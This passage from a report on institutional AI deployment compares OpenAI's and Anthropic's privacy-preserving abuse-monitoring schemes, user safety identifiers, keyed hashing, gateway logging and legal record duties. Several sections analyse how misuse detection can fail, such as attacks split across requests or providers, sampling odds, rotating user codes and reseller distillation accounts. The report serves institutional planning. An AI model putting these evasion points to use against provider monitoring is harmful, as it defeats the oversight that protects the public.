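Both systems are now in use, though neither is open to everyone. OpenAI began rolling out PSP to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI adoption consultancy Convective. EFS had entered public beta by 24 November, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026). On the same day, Europa Press's *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) described it as deployed to its first customers.

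### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

The steps below combine OpenAI's announcement with Convective's summary of the company's implementation guide.

1. **Trigger.** A safety classifier refers an interaction for closer attention, or a sampling policy selects it.
2. **Storage.** The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own storage on Amazon S3 or Microsoft Azure. Each record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete records sooner.
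3. **Keys.** If the customer turns on its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record. OpenAI keeps an index and a note of where each record is, but no copy.
4. **Analysis.** OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together.
5. **Alert.** The customer receives the full alert. OpenAI learns only its category and severity.
6. **Enforcement.** OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate with its own records and, if it wants to appeal, may choose to show OpenAI the relevant content.

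OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the encrypted content itself and the customer controls the keys. The institution would not have to run the storage, but it would depend entirely on the keys to prevent OpenAI's staff from reading the content.

OpenAI can restrict an account based on a category and a severity score, without any of its staff having read the text. If the alert is wrong, the institution has to prove it, and the best proof is usually the conversation. A university might have to send a student's private prompts to OpenAI to clear that student, which is the disclosure it chose ZDR to avoid. It could try explaining the research project first and disclose text only if that fails.

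The trigger may also limit what the system can find. The main reason for comparing requests is to catch attacks split into harmless-looking pieces, but a classifier that examines each piece separately may refer none of them. Detection then depends on the sample. If an attacker sends ten such requests and the system samples one request in ten, the chance that it records at least two, the minimum for a comparison, is about 26%. Neither OpenAI's data terms nor Convective's summary gives the actual sampling rate. OpenAI may well set its classifier to refer mildly suspicious requests too, which would improve the odds of detection but also store more innocent conversations.

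A customer can't count on keeping ZDR for every model. OpenAI reserves the right, with advance written notice, to make particular models ineligible for ZDR or modified monitoring for a specific customer. It then has two alternatives:

- **Private Retention with PSP.** OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs on infrastructure that it manages, and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. For at least one of its interfaces, OpenAI specifies that it may retain flagged content and a sample of requests.
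- **Safety Retention.** If OpenAI reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag as a likely violation, and its staff may read it. Retention of everything else stays the same.

These are the two other arrangements that qualify a customer for European storage. Safety Retention seems a sensible compromise for a university, because OpenAI's reviewers would see only flagged conversations. But a university that has told its researchers "nobody at OpenAI can read this" would have to correct that promise before the change took effect.

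### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system appears to start from a broader set of records. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that analyse a rolling window of traffic, and does not mention using a classifier or sampling to select that traffic. If the window holds all the traffic to a Covered Model, EFS has a better chance than PSP of connecting harmless-looking pieces, but it also stores far more ordinary conversations.

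The customer can keep this data in its own account with Amazon, Microsoft or Google and use its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's software still has to analyse the text, so the customer presumably has to let it decrypt what it needs. The software searches for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for stolen or leaked credentials.

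When the software flags a pattern, it alerts the customer. Customers in the beta investigate these alerts internally (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*), and Anthropic says its own employees don't need to review anything. This arrangement works well for a stolen key, which the university is well placed to handle.

It works less well for a dangerous biology request, because the university may have nobody who can judge it. In its announcement, Anthropic also doesn't say what it learns from a flag or when it would suspend a customer that ignored one. OpenAI receives a category and severity and decides on enforcement itself. Under EFS, an institution may be the only party where a person judges the case.

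Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, and the customer has to turn on each one it wants. If an institution moves its records into its own storage but leaves fully automated review off, Anthropic's reviewers may still read flagged conversations. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, and the options do not change the model's behavior or price, but the cloud company bills the institution for storing, reading and moving the data.

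The temporary ZDR that Anthropic offers in the meantime is less protective than EFS because nobody keeps recent requests that could be searched later. Anthropic still applies its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to all traffic, and it can withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse. But it has accepted, temporarily and for selected customers, the gap that it introduced the June rule to close. That may be reasonable if it keeps regulated customers on models with good filters, but it suggests that Anthropic considers the extra risk from vetted businesses tolerable.

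### How far to trust the privacy promises

Both companies' promises concern who reads the text. Under PSP, OpenAI's personnel cannot see customer content, but its software can and must. Many people will reasonably mind an employee reading their medical questions more than a program scanning them. But the program can still do harm if it wrongly flags a doctor's question about poisons and the hospital's security team opens the conversation. PSP reduces the number of people at the provider who may read the text to nearly zero, but it may increase the number at the user's own workplace. Students who are worried about their university might not consider this an improvement.

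CX Today quotes Anthropic as saying that EFS gives customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". This is nearly true from the provider's side but not from the user's, because ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) leaves no safety record anywhere unless the institution makes one, while EFS creates a store of conversations that a hacker could steal or a court could order the institution to produce. Convective similarly notes that PSP moves retention into a storage account that the customer owns, and Gogia says that ZDR relocates the work of investigation without removing it.

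Outsiders also need a way to check that the software does what the companies say. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that technical guarantees can be stronger and easier to audit than a written policy. Confidential computing, for example, runs a program inside protected hardware so that even the machine's operator can't inspect the data. Remote attestation lets an outsider confirm exactly which program is running. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because an attestation covers only one version of a program. If the provider changes its detector every week to keep up with attackers, someone has to examine each new version, or customers will again have to trust the provider.

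Neither company cited an independent audit when announcing its system. Customers helped test and design both systems, which provides some assurance, since a bank's security team has good reason to look for weaknesses in where its data goes. But these customers care mainly about confidentiality, so they had less reason to measure how often the systems miss an attack.

Providers also don't disclose most of their detection criteria. Anthropic names the kinds of misuse it looks for but not the thresholds, and OpenAI describes categories and severity levels only in general terms. A good argument for this secrecy is that attackers would stay just below a published threshold. But it also prevents a hospital from estimating in advance how many of its toxicologists' questions will raise alerts. Providers could give approved customers error rates measured on test cases without revealing the rules,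 and an institution should ask for these figures before it signs.

Customer-held records also make detection harder, because the text that a provider would normally compare across customers sits in hundreds of separate accounts. OpenAI can still count how many customers have had alerts in the same category, but its staff cannot compare the prompts unless customers share them. Anthropic writes of correlating activity "across time and accounts" but does not specify whether that includes accounts belonging to different customers. An attacker who uses stolen keys from five universities might therefore be harder to find than if the provider kept ordinary 30-day logs.

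### Whether a university or hospital can use these terms

Large teaching hospitals probably have a fair chance of getting ZDR or customer-held records, because they handle regulated data, already use one of the big cloud platforms and often have a security team. Anthropic consulted healthcare and the public sector, among other industries, about EFS. Its list does not include education, although many universities run hospitals.

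Approval is at the provider's discretion. OpenAI requires customers to get prior approval and accept additional conditions. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the request form for the system, warns that completing it does not guarantee access. Anthropic offers its temporary zero data retention (ZDR) for a customer's own internal business applications. A hospital's assistant for clinicians clearly fits that description, but a university's chatbot for 30,000 students is a more doubtful case because students are closer to customers than to employees.

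These systems also don't cover everything that members use. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* notes that PSP excludes the free and paid consumer versions of ChatGPT. A university's terms don't apply when a student switches to a personal account.

Storage costs are unlikely to be the obstacle to keeping records. If 10,000 people each send 20 prompts a day and each exchange takes up ten kilobytes, thirty days of records come to about 60 gigabytes, which costs a dollar or two a month at typical cloud prices. Long transcripts from agents could make this a hundred times larger, and reading the data adds to the bill, but the total would still be small compared with one salary.

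Staffing is much harder. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that with EFS, "the alert queue is now yours to staff". A large bank already has people who review suspicious activity around the clock and are cleared to read confidential material. A major hospital may have a smaller team like this. Many colleges are probably closer to Fontys, which assigned nobody even to track providers' terms.

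For an institution like that, customer-held records could reduce safety, because the provider's reviewers would stop reading flagged conversations and nobody at the institution would take over. Ordinary 30-day logs are probably the better choice for its general chat service, provided it tells users plainly that the provider keeps their text and may read some of it. It should reserve ZDR for projects with patient records or similarly sensitive material, where access is limited to a few known staff. Customer-held records make sense once the institution can name the people who will open alerts and those who will cover for them when they are away.

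## Making users traceable without naming them to the provider

Whoever opens an alert will want to know who sent the request that triggered it. With a gateway, the provider usually can't find out, because everyone's requests arrive under the institution's key. The institution can mostly solve this problem by attaching a code to each request that stays the same for each user but does not name them.

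### What a shared key hides

Suppose, with invented figures, that a campus sends a provider 2 million requests in a month and the provider's software marks 60 as suspicious. Those might come from 60 researchers who each asked one question that looked bad out of context, which wouldn't be surprising at a university with a medical school, or they might all come from one person. The provider may find hints in the wording, but if everyone on campus shares a key, it has no reliable way to tell which.

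Giving each user a stable code makes the two cases easy to distinguish. In the innocent case, the provider finds 60 codes with one suspicious request each, while in the other it finds a single code with 60 suspicious requests out of 80. That 75% rate is 25,000 times the rate for the whole campus and hard to explain by chance. Without such codes, detection across sessions is much weaker because the software cannot link requests from the same user.

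Each user's code has to stay the same from day to day, though. Suppose the university tries to protect privacy by giving everyone a new code each morning, and the abuser sends four requests a day for 20 working days, three of them suspicious each day. The provider sees 20 codes that look like 20 people. Under each code, 75% of requests are suspicious, but four requests are weak evidence, since a toxicologist preparing a lecture could produce the same result. If the provider acts when a code reaches ten suspicious requests, it will catch the abuser on the fourth day if the code is stable, but it will never catch them if the code changes daily.

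The provider could lower its threshold to three, but it would also catch every innocent user who happens to reach three in one afternoon. If one in a thousand of its 10 million users does so each month, that is 10,000 people a month. A block would also lapse overnight, when the abuser gets a new code. The university could still connect the daily codes, because it issued them, but it would have no reason to look unless the provider reported them.

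### OpenAI's safety identifiers

OpenAI calls its version of this code a *safety identifier*. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends but does not require one for any product where individual users interact with a model. The identifier replaces an older field called "user", according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*. The gateway has to send the same code separately through each of OpenAI's interfaces, including those for images and live voice. If it omits the code on one interface, requests sent through that interface become anonymous again.

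The identifier lets OpenAI act against one person. If a user may be breaking its policies, OpenAI can delay the answer while it runs more checks, and withhold it if the request fails them. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks that identifier from its models, while everyone else at the institution keeps their access. OpenAI introduced these rules for GPT-5 and they still refer to that model, but their sample code uses the newer GPT-6.1 Terra, so the same process presumably covers current models.

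Identifiers matter most after OpenAI sends an institution a warning, because the institution usually has seven days to stop the requests before the whole organisation loses access. A university that uses identifiers can have OpenAI's warning and deactivation notices for an identifier sent to the staff who investigate, and they can look up the user in minutes. Otherwise, the university has to spend that week searching its own records, if it has any, for one person among thousands.

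However, codes do not remove the collective risk, because OpenAI can still suspend an organisation for repeated violations even if it has blocked each offender. Its guidance does not specify whether it counts high-risk requests or looks at their share of the total. If it counts them, a campus with 2 million requests a month will reach the limit long before a small laboratory with the same rate of misuse. OpenAI also currently blocks identifiers only for risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, though it warns that the criteria may change. A student who uses the gateway for fraud might therefore cause trouble for the institution without OpenAI blocking the student's code.

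Wrongful blocks are a more serious problem, because OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. A university could investigate, clear the student and issue a new code, but it should get OpenAI's agreement first. OpenAI asks customers to stop blocked users from returning under new accounts, and it could not tell a cleared student with a new code from someone evading a block. However, universities are better than most customers at keeping out people who deserve the block, because a student normally has only one university identity, while someone blocked from a public app can sign up again with another email address.

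A code also identifies the user but not what the user did. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that the reply to an appeal did not specify which prompt had triggered a warning. This is one person's account and concerns an individual user of OpenAI's coding tool. But a university that keeps no content could similarly know which student to question without knowing what to ask about.

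### What other providers accept

Anthropic has an equivalent field but asks less of customers. Its *API Safeguards Tools* makes user codes optional, asks customers to hash any they send, and explains that the codes help Anthropic pinpoint violations. It also advises customers to store an ID with each call and to warn, slow down or suspend repeat offenders themselves. It does not promise that Anthropic will block a single code before acting against the whole customer.

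Microsoft has used such codes mainly to inform the customer. Microsoft's *Use Risks & Safety monitoring in Azure OpenAI Studio (preview)* describes a report on users whose behaviour led its filters to block content, which works only if the customer sends a user code with each request. Microsoft distinguishes this report from its own abuse monitoring, so it is unclear whether sending codes makes the company less likely to suspend everyone. According to Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, the company emails a customer once it has confirmed abuse and, unless the abuse is severe or recurring, usually gives the customer a chance to explain or fix it. Codes should at least help the institution find the account and close it before replying.

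An institution that uses several models can send all of them the same code for each user. Vercel, a cloud company, sells a gateway that does this. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as recipients, each through its own field, and does not list Google's own models. The code is also sent when a request fails at one provider and goes to another. Using one code is convenient, but the three companies could use it to match their records on a person if they compared them. Vercel lets customers override the shared code with separate ones for OpenAI and Anthropic, and a university should probably do so.

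### Choosing the code

The simplest code is the user's email address. The practitioner's blog post *Defender for AI and User Context*, from Journey of the Geek, shows how a developer can attach an employee's email and network address to each request sent to a model in Microsoft's cloud. This removes the need to look up the user when something goes wrong, and it may be acceptable for a hospital if Microsoft already hosts its staff email. It also gives an outside company a record of what each named employee asked.

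OpenAI advises customers to hash the username or email address instead of sending it directly. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string that looks random. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody can feasibly run the function backwards. A provider that receives the hash of a student's address can therefore recognise that student's requests, apparently without learning the address.

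Anyone with a list of email addresses can hash each one and look for a match, without having to reverse the function. Acar, Englehardt and Narayanan, in *Four cents to deanonymize* (2018), calculated that a rented Amazon machine could compute 450 billion hashes a second with MD5, an old and fast function. At that speed, hashing a university's directory of 40,000 people takes less than a millionth of a second. Newer functions are slower, but not by enough to matter with a list this short.

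Keeping the directory private offers limited protection because university addresses tend to follow a guessable pattern, such as first name, dot, surname. Acar and colleagues cite earlier studies that recovered between 42% and 70% of hashed addresses using simple guessing rules and modest computing power. They also found a marketing company that would reverse a hash for four cents.

The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, has already taken legal action over this. In 2024, its staff warned companies against describing hashed data as anonymous, citing the agency's case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that had sent hashed email addresses to Facebook. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp knew Facebook would reverse the hashes, and that Facebook learned who was seeking counselling and used this to target advertisements. A university whose students confide similar things to a chatbot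 should not rely on hashing to hide their identities.

A *keyed hash* fixes this weakness by adding a secret that only the institution has:

code = keyed hash (secret key, provider's name + user's permanent ID)

Anyone trying to match codes to a directory must now guess the key as well as the name, and a 256-bit key has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, too many for any computer to search. Because the provider's name is part of the input, the same student has unrelated codes at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two companies cannot match them without the key. The university can name the student behind a code by recomputing the codes for everyone in its directory, which takes well under a second.

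European regulators recommend a very similar approach. The EDPB (2025), the board of the EU's data protection authorities, describes pseudonymisation as replacing personal data so that linking it back to a person requires extra information, such as a lookup table or a secret key. According to PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025*, the EDPB's guidelines accept keyed hashes or encryption, as long as the secret is hard enough to guess. Acar and colleagues argue that a plain email hash falls outside the legal definition, because anyone can get the list needed to reverse it.

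| Design | What the provider can link | What it cannot link |
|---|---|---|
| No identifier | Requests to the institution | One request to another by the same user, except through content or timing |
| Plain hash of an email address | All of a user's requests; the same user's records at other companies; with a list of addresses, the user's name | Very little |
| Keyed hash specific to each provider | A user's requests to that provider | The code to a name, or to the same user's code at another provider |
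| Named account | All of a user's requests to a known person | Nothing |

A keyed hash seems clearly the best choice for a general gateway. It reveals more than sending no identifier, because the provider can follow one person's questions over time. But it reveals much less than an ordinary ChatGPT seat, where the provider has the user's account details. Named accounts make sense for special access to less restricted models, where the provider needs to know whom the institution has vouched for.

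The method still has weaknesses. A code can't stop users from revealing who they are by pasting in a CV or mentioning their supervisor. Anyone who steals the key and has the directory can name every user, so the key should be kept away from the people and systems that handle conversations. The code also identifies an account, not necessarily the person using it. If a researcher has shared an account key with a colleague, as Stanford allows, or a thief has copied it, a block affects the wrong person.

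Separate codes for each provider also help an attacker who splits a task between two companies' models. If both companies had the same code for a user, they could in principle compare records and detect this, but with separate codes only the institution can connect the two halves. In serious cases, it could offer to tell one company, on request, which of its codes belongs to a user the other has reported, without naming the user.

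If a student's code never changes, the provider can follow that student through an entire degree, and the student's questions may eventually reveal their identity. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, so issuing a new code each academic year would do little to weaken abuse detection. Blocked users would regain access when their codes changed unless the university refused them at its own gateway.

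### How JSTOR cut off MIT

Universities have dealt with much the same problem in electronic journal access. Publishers long let in anyone who connected from a campus network address. With this method, a publisher cannot tell users apart, so if it notices misuse, it may have to shut out the whole organisation (Charlton, 2024, *How OpenAthens helps protect content from misuse*).

This happened to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2010. A review panel described it in detail in MIT's 2013 *Report to the President*. On the evening of 25 September, engineers at JSTOR, a digital library of scholarly journals, noticed a surge in downloads from MIT. Someone took more than 450,000 articles in 11 hours and overloaded a server. JSTOR blocked the network address responsible, but the downloads continued from another. It then blocked the whole range of 256 addresses that contained both.

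MIT's librarians traced the activity to a visitor's computer, but the visitor had registered with a disposable email address and nobody could contact them. Staff disabled the computer's registration. Two weeks later the downloads resumed from the same machine, now using a slightly altered hardware address. Several of JSTOR's servers failed, and its engineers feared that the service might go down worldwide. On 9 October JSTOR blocked every address at MIT, and the entire campus lost access until 12 October because of one unidentified person.

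The downloads began again in late November, more slowly, and JSTOR's monitoring missed them for about a month. By early January they had passed 4.3 million. On 26 December JSTOR asked MIT to make every effort to identify the person responsible, but most of the library's staff were on leave, and nobody replied until 3 January. The next day a network engineer found a laptop under a cardboard box in a basement closet. A few hours later the libraries, unaware of this, told JSTOR that they did not expect to identify anyone. MIT learned the laptop owner's name, Aaron Swartz, only when police arrested him on 6 January.

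The same report suggests that most cases end easily when a university can reach the user. MIT's libraries handled 65 incidents of excessive use that academic year. They usually sent a warning email, which almost always stopped the problem. Most cases came from stolen credentials, and the real owner only had to change a password. The difficult case was the one in which MIT could identify the device but not the person using it.

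On 10 January 2011, MIT began requiring a personal certificate for JSTOR and checking it against its staff and student directory. This ended open access for campus visitors, who could then use JSTOR only from computers in the library. MIT could have introduced the requirement in October, but JSTOR had asked for time to add an explanatory message for users. A sign-in requirement would probably have stopped these downloads, since Swartz was not a member of MIT, although he might have borrowed someone's account.

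MIT gave the Secret Service network logs and a copy of the laptop's captured traffic without a subpoena. It never asked for a prosecution, but federal prosecutors brought charges, and Swartz died by suicide before the case came to trial. A university that can match codes to names should therefore decide in advance when it will do so for the police, because it may have little say over what prosecutors do next.

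### Pseudonyms in federated sign-in

Many publishers now use *federated sign-in*, in which a reader logs in at their own university and the university confirms to the publisher that the reader is a member. The publisher never receives the password and need not receive a name. OASIS's *SAML V2.0 Subject Identifier Attributes Profile Version 1.0* (2019), a technical standard, defines a *pairwise* identifier for this purpose. It is a long-lasting identifier that belongs to only one reader and differs for each publisher, so publishers cannot use it to match their records. The publisher must not be able to turn it back into a general identifier with ordinary effort. One method the standard mentions is to hash the reader's ID together with the publisher's ID and a salt, an extra value that works like a key if the university keeps it secret.

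The standard also bars anyone from reassigning a code, and advises keeping the code the same when a person's name, email address or role changes. AI gateways should follow both rules. If a university builds its codes from email addresses and later gives an old address to a new student, that student could inherit the previous holder's block.

OpenAthens' *If a publisher informs you of suspected misuse of their products* sets out the procedure for libraries that use its sign-in service. The publisher gives the library the user's code and one time at which the user signed in, accurate to the minute. The library passes these to OpenAthens, which identifies the person. Meanwhile, the publisher can block that user alone. If readers connect through a shared proxy instead, the publisher has to supply several times, accurate to the second, and the web addresses involved. Somebody then has to search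 the logs for a match, much as a university without codes would have to do after a warning from OpenAI.

Since version 7.1, OCLC's library proxy, EZproxy, has also let libraries send pseudonymous codes to certain publishers. OCLC's *Pseudonymous identifier administration* describes a screen where staff enter a code to get the username, or the reverse. This is close to what an AI gateway needs, so the technical part is not very demanding. But OCLC and OpenAthens sell these products, and neither gives figures on how often a code leads to the right person.

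Librarians have had reservations about even this much tracking. In *FIM4L Working Group in Talks with Elsevier* (2022), a working group of LIBER, the association of European research libraries, argues that people should be able to do research anonymously. It describes a trial in which users could refuse to send a pseudonym to Elsevier's ScienceDirect. The option worked technically, but some Elsevier services did not support anonymous use, and readers who wanted features such as alerts had to log in again. The group suggests supplementing the technology with contracts and codes of conduct, because a publisher has many other ways to track its users.

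A publisher can also ask readers to identify themselves. Schober (2019), in *Elsevier unilaterally shutting down pseudonymous access to institutionally licensed resources?*, reported that ScienceDirect required an email address and full name from readers who had already signed in through their university, which made their pseudonyms pointless. An AI provider could do the same by requiring personal accounts, so a university that promises its members pseudonymity should get the same promise from the provider.

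The precedent is encouraging, but misuse is easier to detect there than with AI. A publisher can detect bulk downloading by counting, without judging what anyone reads, and a reader who has downloaded 400,000 articles has little defence. A suspicious prompt is much more ambiguous. The code identifies the person equally well in both cases, but a person identified because of a prompt is more likely to be innocent.

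### Resellers that hide their users

Providers have another reason to care who is behind a shared key, because some commercial services resell access to AI models without permission and deliberately hide their customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with the company's models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three rival AI developers that were using the answers to train their own systems. One reseller's network ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed this traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

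A university gateway has honest purposes, but its traffic can look somewhat similar to the provider because many people's unrelated requests arrive through one customer. Anthropic has also strengthened its checks on educational accounts, which it lists among the routes that fraudsters most often exploit. Even universities that have done nothing wrong should expect more questions about who their users are.

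Codes alone do not show that an institution can trace its users. A dishonest reseller can invent a new code for every request, or spread one customer over a hundred codes, and the provider has no direct way to check. But the reseller cannot easily produce a real person with a real reason for the request. A provider could therefore test an institution by occasionally reporting a code and asking what the institution found when it investigated. A university with a keyed hash, a directory and someone to answer email could reply the same day without revealing the user's name.

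## Deciding what to log and who may read it

A university can use a stable code to identify which student sent a suspicious request, but not to see what the student asked. Suppose a provider warns a university that one code sent several high-risk chemistry requests two weeks earlier. The university matches the code to a doctoral student, who says she was checking the hazards of a synthesis for her thesis. If the provider has kept no record of the requests, whether anyone can confirm her account depends on what the university's own gateway logged.

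### Four levels of logging

| Level | What an investigator could establish | What a leak, subpoena or curious administrator could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Usage totals only | Whether campus use was unusually high that day | Almost nothing about any one person |
| Metadata by user | When the student's account sent requests, how many, to which model and from which network address | Who uses AI, how heavily and at what hours |
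| Content kept but sealed until a defined trigger | The exact prompts and answers, once someone approves access | Everything the student typed, if someone breaks the seal or a court orders the university to open it |
| Content open to routine review | The same, without waiting, and perhaps before the provider's warning | Everything, to every reviewer and to anyone who steals a reviewer's password |

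Metadata would settle many cases of account theft, for example if the requests came from a foreign network while the student was teaching a class. But it can't show whether her own chemistry questions were innocent. Metadata can also be sensitive, since a log might show that someone opened a counselling assistant at 3 a.m. on six nights in a row. UC San Diego's privacy policy (2022) therefore applies the same access rules to network address logs and message contents.

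Summaries are a possible middle level between metadata and content. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes giving teachers a short summary of each student's session instead of the transcript. This may work well for teaching, but a summary is poor evidence in a dispute over one sentence, because the software may have omitted or misrepresented that sentence.

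According to the University of Minnesota's *Privacy and Data Collection*, the university's gateway stores no prompts or responses, sends none to outside logging systems and uses only "zero retention" models. This protects users well, because there is no archive for a hacker to steal or an administrator to browse. But after an incident, there may be no copy of the text at either the university or the provider, which leaves the chemistry student with no way to prove her innocence if the provider has blocked her code. Minnesota doesn't yet allow health records on the gateway, and its policy seems reasonable for general use. It would be a poor policy for a laboratory that has special access to less restricted biology models and that the university has promised to supervise.

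The campusGenAI platform at UMass Amherst stores chats until the user deletes them, so that users can return to them. A small number of developers can access the data if university policies require it, and the university may review it "in rare circumstances". This is close to sealed content, but the protection is mostly a promise about how staff will behave. The stored chats are also a weak source of evidence, because someone who has misused the platform can delete them. The platform offers temporary chats as a privacy option, which UMass Amherst describes as "no-storage" but deletes only after 30 days.

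Hospitals are less free to keep no logs. The guide for academic medical centres, *IT Infrastructure and Security*, recommends an audit log that nobody can alter, with metadata showing who made each call, from which application, to which model and when. A hospital that wants to catch staff snooping would also need to record which patient's file the assistant opened, as Duke does. For agents, the guide recommends logging each action, what triggered it and whether a person reviewed it first. Those records would have helped with the deleted research files in the earlier example.

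### Laws that require records and laws that limit them

HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Protections Policy* (2026) cites these rules, along with federal security standards for choosing which events to log and reviewing the logs, but it doesn't specify which fields to log for AI or how long to keep them. HIPAA does not clearly require a hospital to keep the full text of every prompt, and a log that contains patients' details needs the same protection as the original records. A hospital could therefore reasonably keep metadata for all AI use, and full text only for assistants that affect treatment.

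American universities must also follow FERPA, the student-records law. It generally lets students see the education records a university keeps about them, and restricts disclosure to outsiders. Stored chats linked to a named student could well count as education records. UC San Diego already tells students to use FERPA requests to get their records from its online course system after a course closes. FERPA offers less protection against curious staff. It allows officials with a legitimate educational interest to see records without the student's consent, so a university that keeps chats needs its own stricter rule for staff access.

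Public bodies also have reason to keep records because citizens may be entitled to see them. Raw Story's *Reword this without sound like we broke the law* (2026) reports that the news outlet Transformer obtained the ChatGPT logs of a city manager in Kingsland, Georgia. The city had passed a data centre ordinance, mostly written by ChatGPT, without a public hearing, and the manager had sent the chatbot the request quoted in the article's title. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues that the public has a right to see officials' prompts, just as it has a right to know who helped write a policy.

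The US National Archives takes a narrower view. As Marcum (2026) summarises it, federal employees' prompts are federal records only if agencies maintain them on their own systems. This gives an agency that wants to avoid scrutiny a reason to store nothing. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, object that agencies that fail to create such records shield their decisions from oversight. The objection is strong for officials drafting laws, but it doesn't apply to a student asking a public university's chatbot about depression. A public university should therefore probably separate administrative use from student use before deciding how long to keep logs.

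European law puts more pressure on institutions to limit logging. Under the GDPR, an institution needs a lawful basis and a specific purpose for its logs, may collect only what that purpose requires, and must delete data it no longer needs. Users can also ask for a copy of their data. In Germany, works councils have a say over technology that can monitor employees, which allowed the council at Bonn's hospital to refuse usage statistics on staff. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) quotes the German Constitutional Court's reasoning that blanket retention of telecommunications data is a serious intrusion, partly because it "can evoke a sense of being watched permanently". That ruling concerned metadata about calls and messages, so a European university can't assume that leaving the text out of its logs solves the privacy problem.

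Governments can also demand records that an institution holds. In 2025 the University of California gave the federal Department of Education personal information about roughly 160 students, staff and faculty at Berkeley for an investigation into alleged antisemitism. The University of California Student Association complained in *Concerns Regarding Disclosure of Personal Information to Federal Government* (2025) that the university had not clearly explained the legal basis for the disclosure. Berkeley's chancellor chose to notify the people concerned, according to the UCSD Faculty Association's *Request for transparency over release of personal information to federal agencies* (2025). The UC Academic Council (2025) then asked the university to consult its own legal experts on whether it could contest or narrow such demands. These statements do not mention AI logs, but an archive of prompts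 about Gaza would be an obvious target for a similar investigation.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can override a deletion schedule as well as demand existing records. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, so that the newspaper could look for evidence. The court refused OpenAI's request to reconsider. According to the law firm Duane Morris in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the court reasoned that even short-lived data can be critical evidence once a lawsuit has begun, and that it was too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate.

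According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the preservation order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. Customers using ZDR were also excluded because OpenAI had never stored their prompts or responses.

The order could therefore have treated students at the same university differently depending on whether they used a gateway on default API terms or the university's Edu workspace, and few students would have known which they were using. OpenAI would have kept the gateway conversations past the usual 30 days, while it could delete the Edu conversations on schedule.

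OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved on 9 October. OpenAI still held some data from April to September. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the continuing duty excluded data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. In a separate dispute that followed, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million older conversations. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), that sample again excluded Enterprise and Edu customers, and this time all API customers.

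Even under ZDR, a court can order a university to preserve conversations stored by its own gateway, and the same applies to customer-held records. An institution that promises to delete chats after 30 days should therefore mention that a lawsuit can extend the period. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, the lecturer Ryan Kriger argues that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data to begin with.

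### Whether people ask less when they expect to be watched

Even if logs are never leaked or obtained by court order, logging may also do harm by discouraging people from asking questions they have every right to ask. Much of the evidence for such "chilling effects" comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance online. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) used Google Trends to follow 282 search terms in eleven countries before and after the revelations. Independent raters had scored the terms for sensitivity. In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker says that US searches fell by around 5% for terms that raters thought could get them into trouble with the government.

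The legal scholar Penney found a larger effect in a 2016 study of Wikipedia. He counted 32 months of views for 48 English-language articles on topics that the US government associates with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb". Average monthly views fell from about 2.8 million before the revelations to 2.2 million afterwards, or about 19%. A regression that allowed for the existing trend showed an immediate fall of over 30%, or just under 25% once he excluded the article on Hamas, whose traffic had soared during two conflicts in Gaza. Without that article, monthly views went from growing by about 41,000 a month to shrinking by about 26,000.

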